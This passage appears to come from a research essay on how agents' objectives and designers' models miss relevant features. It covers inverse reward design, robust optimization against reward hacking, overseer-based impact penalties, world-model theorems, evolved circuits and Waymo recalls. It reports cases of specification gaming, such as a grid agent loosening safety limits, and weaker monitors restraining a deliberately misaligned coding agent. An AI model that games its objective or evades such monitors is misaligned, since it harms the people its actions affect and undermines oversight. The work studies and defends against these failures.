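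A person who says which of two outcomes is better provides at most one bit. A large company could collect 2.3 million such answers, but 2.3 trillion would be nearly 300 from everyone on Earth. The baseline matters much less than attainability. Reducing it a hundredfold, to 0.0001, only raises the part in brackets to 5.6 bits. The bound is therefore a serious obstacle only if even the most attainable outcome is extremely unlikely to be attainable. (It is also only a minimum, so an objective with enough bits could still be unsafe.)

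Marklund and colleagues think attainability is usually that low. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An outcome is the record of every prompt, log and piece of data the agent will ever receive, and hardly any exact record will be attainable. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

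### Do similar outcomes have similar values?

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. For the energy grid, this would mean that an agent couldn't use what it learned about how bad a blackout is on Monday to estimate how bad one would be on Tuesday. This assumption is unrealistic, and it makes the bound much larger.

Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes form independent clusters and all the outcomes in a cluster have the same value. The formula is the same except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cluster. They argue that clustering barely helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, a deterministic environment makes either all the outcomes in a cluster attainable or none of them, so the cluster is no more attainable than a single outcome.

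The size of the bound depends mostly on that assumption. In a cluster of a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the bound stays at 2.3 million bits if the outcomes are attainable only together. If each outcome's chance is independent of the others', the probability that at least one is attainable is about 63%, and the bound falls to less than 4 bits. Real clusters are presumably somewhere in between, and the theorem doesn't determine where.

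Designers could make clusters more attainable by making them broader. A capable agent could probably achieve "the grid runs all year with few outages," for example. But a broad cluster is less likely to have a single value, a difficulty that Savage's small worlds shared. In Marklund and colleagues' example, most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. This reduces outages but creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

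The theorem also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what the agent can attain. This seems doubtful too, since people have long arranged the world to make good outcomes easy to reach. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same three authors, points out that the state of the world already carries information about preferences. For example, people want oxygen, which the air contains, because they evolved here.

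That later paper also replaces the single threshold with a scale. The top is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the bottom is the value of a course of events unrelated to their preferences. An outcome in which a robot knocks over a vase is slightly below the top. If the recommendation site would have stayed at 16 without the agent, and the bottom of the scale is zero, then ending at 14.1 loses about 12% of the value, which is harmful but hardly catastrophic.

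### Optimizing less

The site in the table did best when the agent had gone only part of the way to its maximum. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result in general. Their limited agent starts from a spread of policies that are the best available to somebody who knows nothing about the environment. It then shifts towards policies that score well on the objective, but is penalized for moving away from where it started. However little information the designers can provide, they can do better on average than the starting policies by using some objective that contains no more than that information and some amount of optimization. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

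This is encouraging, but designers can't learn from it when to stop. The objective in the proof is also a faint copy of people's true preferences with random noise added, whereas designers' omissions aren't random, because they tend to leave out whatever is hard to measure. The designers of the recommendation site can see the objective rise from 10 to 14, but they can't tell from that that utility has fallen from 20 back to 16.

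### Treating the objective as evidence

Designers could also have the agent treat its stated objective as a clue to what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Alice tests it on grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. A robot that takes the objective literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

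Inverse reward design assumes that Alice chose an objective that leads to good behavior *in the environment she had in mind*. The robot considers many possible true objectives and asks how well each would explain Alice's choice. If w is a possible true objective and w̃ is the one Alice wrote down, the rule is:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × expected value, according to w, of what w̃ makes the robot do in training)

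Here β measures how good Alice is at designing objectives. There was no lava in training, so an objective that penalizes lava explains her choice exactly as well as one that rewards it. The robot should therefore remain as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

Uncertainty about the lava's value isn't enough to make the robot avoid it. Suppose crossing saves time worth two points, and the robot assigns equal probability to the lava itself being worth −10, 0 or +10. The lava's average value is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected value will cross, for an expected gain of two points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk aversion. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around, because crossing could lose eight points.

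In the harder versions of their test, the designer had not built a lava detector, and the robot had only raw sensor readings in which lava looked different from other terrain. It still avoided the lava. The method can therefore handle a feature the designer didn't list, but only if the robot's sensors can pick it up. The same caution would keep the robot off an unfamiliar bridge. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the method needs a prior over true objectives, which somebody has to supply. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the method doesn't scale to large, complex settings. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes Alice's job easier by letting her write a separate objective for each of several environments and combining them as evidence, but this reveals what she thinks of lava only if one of those environments contains it.

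*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tests a related method that doesn't require a prior. The method assumes only that the true reward has a certain correlation with the stated one in situations that a trusted reference policy visits. The agent then trains to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this assumption. The lower the assumed correlation, the more the method discourages departures from the reference policy.

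Liu and colleagues tried this in five settings, including traffic control, insulin dosing and training a language model. In a simulated pandemic, the stated reward left out political costs, which had as much weight in the true reward as infections. When they scored the agents on features omitted from the training reward, their main method's worst-case performance barely fell. A variant assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of listed features. It did better than the main method when the list was right, but its performance dropped when the list was incomplete.

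The method's weak point is the choice of correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. The correlation also gives no information about situations that the reference policy never visits, where unlisted features are especially likely to matter. Training should steer the agent away from these situations, but some agents visited them anyway, and Liu and colleagues excluded those runs when they calculated the worst-case scores.

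### Penalizing large changes

If the agent on the recommendation site had to leave diversity and well-being unchanged, any gain in its objective would also be a gain in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for their model in general, provided the objective values the named attributes correctly. But the restriction can also prevent improvements. With diversity and well-being each fixed at 7, the remaining budget is only 2, which is already divided between revenue and engagement in the best possible way, so utility would stay at 16 and never reach 20.

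It is also hard to tell an agent to preserve attributes that nobody has listed. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe and extend, uses a set of substitute goals. Before each action, the agent works out how well it could achieve each goal after taking the action and how well it could after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences, whether they are gains or losses:

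penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

The agent then maximizes its reward minus λ times the penalty, usually after some rescaling. Suppose a robot can earn 10 points by a short route that breaks a vase, or 8 by a detour that changes nothing. If breaking the vase lowers the score on three of the substitute goals by one point each and λ is 1, the short route is worth 7, so the robot takes the detour. Designers hope that an action with large effects on many different goals probably also affects what people really want, even if that isn't one of the goals.

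But the penalty would have been zero for the robot that dirtied the rug, because none of its substitute goals could have depended on a feature missing from its model. Saisubramanian and colleagues make this criticism of the approach in general. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) similarly concludes that such measures work only in fairly simple settings like grid worlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of its environment.

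Overman and Bayati replace the substitute goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models or any other program that scores actions. The penalty is now how much an action's scores differ from those of a safe default, such as doing nothing or deferring to somebody. They also adjust λ as the agent works. If ℓ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, and α is the violation rate the designers are willing to accept, then after each step:

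new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

With α at 5% and η at 1, a violation raises λ by 0.95 and each clean step lowers it by 0.05, so λ stays level over time when exactly one step in 20 is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate will not exceed the target α, even if the environment changes or someone chooses the situations maliciously, as long as a high enough λ prevents violations.

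They tested this on coding tasks, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent, and on text-based games that record unethical acts. Violation rates were close to the targets in both. In the games, the agent behaved much more ethically and still earned its rewards.

The guarantee covers only detected violations. If nobody counts a dirty rug as a violation, λ will drift down while the robot ruins rugs. The rule also responds to failures only after they happen, so a 5% limit is reasonable for spoiled test runs but not for intrusions.

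### Changing the objective along the way

Overman and Bayati's method updates how cautious the agent is, but not its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider updating the objective itself. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world, then give the agent a new objective, keep the old one or switch the agent off.

The designers should name the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility a small increase adds divided by the budget it uses. On the recommendation site, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement quality have sensitivities of 0.5, while diversity and well-being have sensitivities of about 0.07, so the designers should name revenue and engagement quality, as they did originally. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1. Increasing revenue and engagement quality further would make diversity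 and well-being the more sensitive pair, so the designers should stop the optimization or change the objective at this point. The site then reaches a utility of 20 and stays there, even though the designers name only two attributes at a time.

Updating also works well with a limit on side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if people always name the most and the least sensitive attributes and the agent leaves the rest alone, the process ends at the best possible state. The site gets there in two steps, as the agent first trades diversity against revenue until both are at 5, then does the same with well-being and engagement quality.

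These results assume a cooperative agent. It must not waste resources, so anything it takes from an unnamed attribute goes to a named one. Otherwise, it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately. It must also change the world slowly compared with how often people check on it, and must not interfere with their ability to change its objective.

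People also have to notice the side effects. A test of whether the agent finished its task may not reveal them, so Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added a separate grader to look for changes outside the task. Marklund and colleagues' bound applies only to objectives fixed in advance. They see continual updating as a promising way around it, but leave open when it would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

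In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, designers can give the agent an incomplete list, but they have to know which attributes matter most at each moment. They can't rank an attribute they have never thought of.

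## Must the gap widen outside the sandbox?

Designers often learn which features matter by watching an agent in a sandbox. Once customers use the agent, it will encounter things the sandbox never contained, so one would naturally expect the model gap to widen. To say that the gap must widen is a stronger claim.

### One claim for each measure

The claim that the gap widens outside the sandbox can mean that the designer's model lacks more relevant features in open use than in the sandbox, or that the missing features lower expected utility more in open use. If "must" means that the gap widens for every agent and every sandbox, one counterexample is enough to refute either version.

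Suppose open use includes everything that was possible in the sandbox, with the same actions, combinations of feature values and utilities. Any case that made a feature relevant in the sandbox can still happen outside, so the feature remains relevant. If the designers add nothing to their list, the number of relevant features missing from it stays the same or goes up.

The same reasoning doesn't work for loss, which depends on how often things happen. Testers may fill a sandbox with difficult cases, so missing features might waste half an hour per run there but only 18 seconds per run in ordinary use, a hundredth as much. But if the testers did 1,000 runs and the customers do a million, the total loss rises from 500 hours to 5,000.

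### Reasons to expect a wider gap

Conditions that were fixed in the sandbox start to vary outside it. If every test container is set to English, the language setting isn't a feature of the sandbox, because it can't take a different value until the system leaves it. Twenty yes-or-no conditions like this have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations and form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. They add at most 20 features to the count, but their combinations can add a lot to the loss. Suppose each condition is unusual on 1% of runs, independently of the others, and a run fails whenever two or more are unusual at once. About 1.7% of runs will fail, even though tests that changed one condition at a time would all have passed.

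Testers who have listed the 20 conditions can check every on/off combination of each pair in eight runs. In the first run, all the conditions are off. Each condition is on in four of the other seven runs, with a different set of four for each condition (there are 35 such sets). Any two sets of four out of seven overlap, so both conditions in a pair are on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition is also on at least once without the other. The number of combinations is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems, provided that trouble comes from pairs and somebody has listed the conditions.

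Longer tasks give an agent more chances to encounter a feature its designers didn't list. If the chance is 0.1% at each step, it is about 2% over a 20-step task and 63% over a 1,000-step task. The loss per task can therefore increase as tasks get longer, even if the environment hasn't changed.

Other people and agents also adapt. In a sandbox, simulated sellers might follow a script when an agent haggles with them. Real sellers could discover that the agent accepts any price within its budget and start charging it more. Whether a seller recognizes the agent then becomes a relevant feature. Tests before release are unlikely to reveal this, because sellers learn how the agent behaves only by dealing with it.

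Finally, a more capable agent can make more features relevant. A password in an old file matters only to an agent that can log in somewhere. New abilities never make a relevant feature irrelevant, for the same reason that adding situations to the sandbox doesn't. But they can reduce the loss. An agent that can install a missing package loses a minute where a less capable agent would have failed.

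### A world bigger than any agent

In 2024 the computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*. As Jeen (2025) reports in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, they define it as the claim that in many decision problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. The agent can't perceive the whole state of the world or represent the best action in every state, so it has to act on a limited understanding. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton considers the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents. Other people's thoughts matter to us, and he sees no way to simulate them.

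Javed and Sutton argue that faster computers may not solve the problem, because more computing power also makes the world more complex. Jeen describes two reasons. First, sensors become more detailed. Today's smartphone cameras, for example, can generate more data in a week than was used to train the language model GPT-3. Second, other agents get more computing power too. You can simulate a game of Go against a beginner by treating the beginner's moves as almost random, but simulating a game against the program AlphaZero requires a model of its entire strategy.

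This is a good reason to doubt that computing power alone will close the gap, but it doesn't show that the gap will widen. If a world contains 1,000 equally large agents and they all double in size, each is still a thousandth of the total. More detailed sensors don't necessarily add relevant features either, since a sharper picture of a kitchen may show nothing new that matters to the task.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) builds the difference in size between agent and environment into its mathematics. It treats an agent as a finite region of a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn black or white depending on their neighbors. In this model, the environment stays bigger than the agent however much the agent grows.

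Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent that seeks "interactivity" does worse if it stops learning. In the version they tested, interactivity is how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, compared with a copy that has stopped learning. An agent that has itself stopped learning scores zero, so the result follows almost directly from the choice of objective. It doesn't show that an agent with a different objective, such as a robot vacuum that cleans floors, has to keep learning.

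*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) interprets the hypothesis to mean that learners should track the world rather than try to memorize it. This standard is also easier for designers to meet, because their list only has to fit the conditions the agent faces now. They can, for example, delete an entry about a software package nobody uses any more.

Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which is that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. Jeen expects the world to stay big in the short run, but thinks it will probably get smaller in the long run as models improve. Even if it does get smaller for the networks, it could still be big for the people who test them.

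### Reasons to expect a narrower gap

Sandboxes have unlisted features of their own. A test container may hold the answer to the task, a program that grades it, and files left by earlier agents. A customer's computer has no grading program for an agent to interfere with. Some sandboxes are learned models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained to simulate the environments in which agents work. On a simulated computer of this kind, a file might disappear between two commands, which would be very unlikely on a real disk.

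Suppose the designers' model of a sandbox lacks 12 relevant features, eight of them artificial ones that exist only there. If release removes those eight and adds five others that the model lacks, the number missing falls from 12 to nine. If every missing feature causes the same loss per run, the total loss per run also falls by a quarter. The gap therefore doesn't have to widen by either measure, though it still may.

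Most actions have local effects, which is why inertia is usually a safe assumption. The number of relevant features therefore depends more on the agent's reach than on the size of the world. A robot that makes tea in a hotel kitchen doesn't face ten times as many relevant features if the hotel has ten times as many rooms. A coding agent with an internet connection has a much longer reach, so this is less reassuring in its case.

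Designers can also restrict where and when an agent operates. A company might allow its driverless cars only on streets it has mapped, and only in dry weather, so that driving conditions stay close to those it has tested. But these rules can cover only conditions that somebody has listed and the car can detect. A rule against driving in the rain won't keep a car off a street flooded by a burst pipe.

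Finally, designers learn from how their systems perform in use. In the podcast, the interviewer points out that some newer self-driving car companies have trained their systems mainly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed replies that their engineers must have trained a system, found that the simulator differed unacceptably from real roads, and corrected it, several times over. Javed objects that this takes a large team and that the simulator improves only when a person notices an error. An agent that learns its own model can correct it from experience.

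### What a competent agent must have learned

Several theorems show that, under certain conditions, an agent can't be competent unless it has learned a model of its environment. Such a *world model* predicts what will happen after each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

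Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision and must still choose well after known changes to its environment. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To decide well there without experimenting, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all such decision problems, if an agent chooses optimally after every change in a large class, its choices reveal the causes and effects that influence the outcome. If it chooses nearly optimally, its choices reveal those causes and effects approximately.

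An agent's choices can reveal its model. Suppose an agent should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. An experimenter tells it that a machine will make it rain with probability p, and that otherwise the weather will be as usual. If the usual chance of rain is q, the total chance is p + (1 − p)q. The experimenter raises p gradually and finds that the agent starts to take the umbrella at p = 12.5%. Solving 0.125 + 0.875q = 0.3 gives q = 20%, a figure the agent's choices depend on even though it may never have stated it.

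Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the idea to goals that take several steps. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent will pull it 100 times, and must first choose whether its goal is to open the door at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 69 or less and "at most k" when k is 70 or more, so the point where it switches reveals the 70%.

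Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Let n be the largest number of subgoals, one after another, that the agent can handle. For every goal up to that length, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that somebody could estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

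For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent has only half the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.5), n = 101 gives the same limit. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a good model if it can pursue long enough goals.

The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If P is one in a thousand, the limit with n = 51 and δ = 0 is about 0.006, six times P. The agent needn't have learned that the event is possible, even though a rare event may be the most harmful. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step doesn't need a world model.

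The researchers tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models. The models' average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The original theorem covered only agents that see the whole state of their environment and never choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average, so an agent can do badly on some tasks. But Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.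 For example, if every test container is set to English, an agent can do perfectly without representing the language setting.

These theorems also assume a fixed description of the world. Richens and colleagues' version uses a closed environment, with a finite set of states and probabilities that never change. The changes that Richens and Everitt consider don't include adding variables. In an open environment, the real world may not be among the possibilities the agent can consider, which *Embedded Agency* lists as a basic problem for agents that are part of their environment. The theorems therefore don't show that an agent that was competent in a sandbox has a good model of the world outside.

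Even inside the sandbox, success on tests can be misleading. Vafa et al. (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, examined models that play games, solve logic puzzles and navigate. The models did well on existing tests of their world models, but more demanding measures revealed inconsistencies that can cause failures on slightly different tasks.

### The agent's model and the designer's

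Even so, the theorems suggest that making an agent more broadly competent tends to improve its model of whatever it has to deal with. Its designers, however, can train a better agent without learning anything new about its environment.

Suppose an environment has 100 relevant features. The designers' model includes 60 of them and the agent's includes 50, with 45 in both. With more training, the agent learns another 30, five from the designers' list and 25 that the designers missed.

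| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the designers' model | 40 | 40 |
| Missing from the agent's model | 50 | 20 |
| In the agent's model but not the designers' | 5 | 30 |

The model gap hasn't changed, but the agent now knows about six times as many features that its designers missed. It may use this knowledge to get past unlisted obstacles, which would reduce the loss. It may also find unlisted routes, which could be harmless or disastrous.

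Richens and Everitt hope designers could catch up by extracting the agent's model. They mention a finding that the program AlphaFold predicts protein structures accurately but has not improved our understanding of how proteins fold. They argue that if a controller is capable and robust enough, people can always extract a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues see this as a way to oversee agents that know more about the world than their supervisors do.

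Extraction could correct a designer's estimates, but it is much less promising for discovering unlisted features. To ask the agent about the lever, the experimenter had to describe a goal in terms of pulling the lever and opening the door. The method recovers the probabilities of moving between states that somebody can already name. It could also be extremely slow. An environment described by 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, so with only five actions there are about 5.5 trillion probabilities to estimate.

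### When features appear and designers repair

Over time, the size of the gap depends on how quickly relevant features appear and how quickly designers deal with them. As an illustration, suppose that r unlisted relevant features appear each month, and that designers find and fix each one at rate d. If N features are missing, the designers fix about dN a month. The gap stops changing when dN = r, so it settles near r/d. Starting from N₀, the gap after t months is:

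N(t) = r/d + (N₀ − r/d)e^(−dt)

The table compares two products that each have 40 missing features at release. The first has a stable group of customers. The second keeps getting new tools and new kinds of customers, so features appear three times as fast.

| | r per month | d per month | At release | After a year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | 2 | 0.1 | 40 | 26 | 20 |
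| Expanding product | 6 | 0.1 | 40 | 54 | 60 |

The gap narrows for one product and widens for the other, although both are in open use and their designers make repairs equally quickly. An agent that corrects its own model might do so faster than its designers correct theirs. If the agent's correction rate were 0.5 for the stable product, its gap would settle at four features, compared with 20 for the designers.

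Updates, new permissions, more capable models and people who try to exploit the agent would all increase r. Restricting where the agent can operate would reduce r. Better monitoring, a larger repair team or an AI system that searches for problems would increase d. Unlisted routes tend to lower d because they look like ordinary successes. Repairs can also introduce new problems. If every two repairs add one unlisted feature on average, the gap settles at twice r/d.

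The model treats all features alike, but designers find common problems sooner than rare ones. Suppose one common feature and one rare feature appear every month, and designers fix a feature only after it first causes trouble. That takes two months on average for a common feature and 100 for a rare one. The gap eventually settles at two common features and 100 rare ones.

Each feature in this example causes trouble once before the designers fix it. If a common problem causes a loss of 10 hours and a rare one, an intrusion, causes a loss of 500, the total settles at 510 hours a month, almost all of it from intrusions. The total would be the same if the rare features took 1,000 months to cause trouble, although 1,000 of them would then have yet to do so. Faster repairs after an intrusion wouldn't reduce this loss. The designers would have to find the features before they caused trouble, or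 limit the damage a single intrusion could do.

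## What happened when systems left their test environments

Companies seldom publish how fast unlisted features appear in their products or how fast designers deal with them. In the closest thing to a controlled experiment, researchers in the 1990s used a search algorithm to design electronic circuits on real hardware, then tried to work out what the circuits relied on.

### A circuit with a part that went nowhere

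Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, set out to produce a circuit that could distinguish a low tone from a high one. The input was an electrical wave that repeated either 1,000 or 10,000 times a second, and the circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson used a chip made of small logic cells that a computer can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbors. An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock or some timing components. Thompson allowed neither, although each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to time.

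The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average outputs for the two frequencies. It kept the best string and bred 49 new ones from high-scoring parents, with a few random changes. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages.

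To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of those had no wired path to the output. One cell's logic output was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

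Engineers usually model a chip like this as logic gates that pass ones and zeros along wires. In that model, a cell with no path to the output can't be relevant. The designer's model was therefore missing relevant features even in a corner of one chip, with one input, one output and a task describable in one sentence.

In the search for unnecessary cells, holding certain cells fixed had effects too small for the automatic test to detect, but the damage was noticeable once all of them were fixed. The eight small delays posed the same problem, since each seemed safe to ignore.

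The chip had stayed within about 5°C of 31°C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for one tone began to flicker. The output for the other tone began to flicker when the laboratory windows were open on a cool evening. Temperature became relevant only outside the original range, so here the gap did widen by count as well as by loss.

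Moving the design to another part of the same chip lowered the best circuit's score by about 7%. But another circuit in the final population was within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations, about seven hours of testing at five seconds per circuit, restored perfect performance. Nobody had to identify what was different about the new position.

For a more lasting solution, Thompson proposed scoring every circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A designer has to think of temperature and voltage before varying them. Using separate batches is cleverer, because it would also vary properties of the silicon that nobody had listed.

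### An oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a later attempt at the same university to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave on its own. The parts were ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, and the target was 25,000 cycles a second. Random circuits hardly ever oscillate, so the scoring formula also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

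Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and these waves were stable enough to pass during the two milliseconds when the test sampled the output. The tracks on the printed circuit board acted as an aerial. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage also rose when somebody's hand came near.

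Other circuits depended on the equipment around them. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them gave them a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They would restart whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, because people simulate only the influences they consider relevant. This is convincing for a simulation that leaves out radio waves. It doesn't rule out a more detailed simulation surprising the people who wrote it, for the same reasons that apply to any digital sandbox with complete source code. But detail didn't help much in this case. The researchers simulated an oscillator with all the stray capacitance they expected to find in the real one, and the simulated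 version didn't oscillate.

If somebody had taken the radio out of the laboratory and away from the computers, the designer's model would no longer have been missing the effect of their radio waves, but the circuit would have stopped getting good scores. The number of relevant features missing from the model could therefore have fallen while the circuit's performance got worse.

These experiments are evidence that even a tiny task can have a large gap before anything leaves the laboratory. They are poor evidence of how common such gaps are, because people remember them for their odd results and the algorithm was free to use anything that raised the score. Ordinary chip designers make the chip fit their list of relevant features by forbidding the arrangements that would produce most of these effects. Thompson explains that they do this to keep digital logic a valid model of the chip.

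### Crashes per mile

Designers of driverless cars can't shape the streets in the same way. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to several other cities. Crash reports and recalls provide a record of its cars over years of real use.

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property and events that weren't crashes, such as running over small debris, which left 736 crashes. After reading the description of each one, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of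 them to the police.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

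Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now runs to the end of June 2026. It uses crashes that caused injuries, whoever was at fault, and adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The company has released these figures several times as its mileage has grown:

| Driverless miles so far | Crashes with serious or fatal injuries | Crashes with any reported injury |
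|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 92% fewer than human drivers | 82% fewer |
| 220 million (March 2026) | 94% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271 million (June 2026) | 95% fewer | 82% fewer |

The first row comes from an earlier update by Waymo and the second from Waymo (2026). Each row includes all the miles in the rows above it, so the steady 82% suggests that the newer miles were about as safe, relative to human driving, as the older ones.

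The improvement in the middle column, from 92% to 95%, is weaker evidence than it looks. In the latest figures, there were 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which means about three crashes instead of an expected 58. If the human rate stayed about the same, 92% fewer at 170 million miles also means about three crashes. The whole improvement would therefore be consistent with no serious crashes in the next 100 million miles. At the earlier rate, we would expect about two over that distance, with roughly a one-in-six chance of none.

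Harm per mile seems to have stayed far below the human level and may have fallen. Total harm has probably risen, because Waymo's fleet drives more. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) put the fleet's mileage at about two million a week in October 2025, and Waymo put it at over four million in its 170-million-mile update. At the company's average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, injury crashes would have risen from about 1.3 to 2.7 a week.

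These figures also don't measure the model gap directly. In many of the crashes, another driver hits a Waymo car from behind, which its designers have certainly thought of. The figures also compare Waymo cars with human drivers, who have gaps of their own, rather than with a car whose designers had missed nothing.

### Surprises found in service

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to five miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Drivers in the United States generally have to wait while the arm is out because children may be crossing. Waymo found the cause in October, according to its own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

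The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no known trouble of this kind until an August update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on. The designers had accounted for each part separately but had apparently missed how the two would interact.

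Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on November 17 and recorded no collisions from the fault. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after the company said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

One incident the following January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. The remote worker was there to help with uncertain cases, so the safeguard had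 added another feature, the worker's answer, that could cause a failure.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. In the appearance-and-repair model, the repair rate for this problem was lower than the company's chronology suggested.

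Other surprises followed as Waymo's fleet grew. In April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, detected that the water might be too deep to cross, and slowed down but drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars. The agent's model included the water, but the agent didn't respond to it properly. As a temporary measure, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely.

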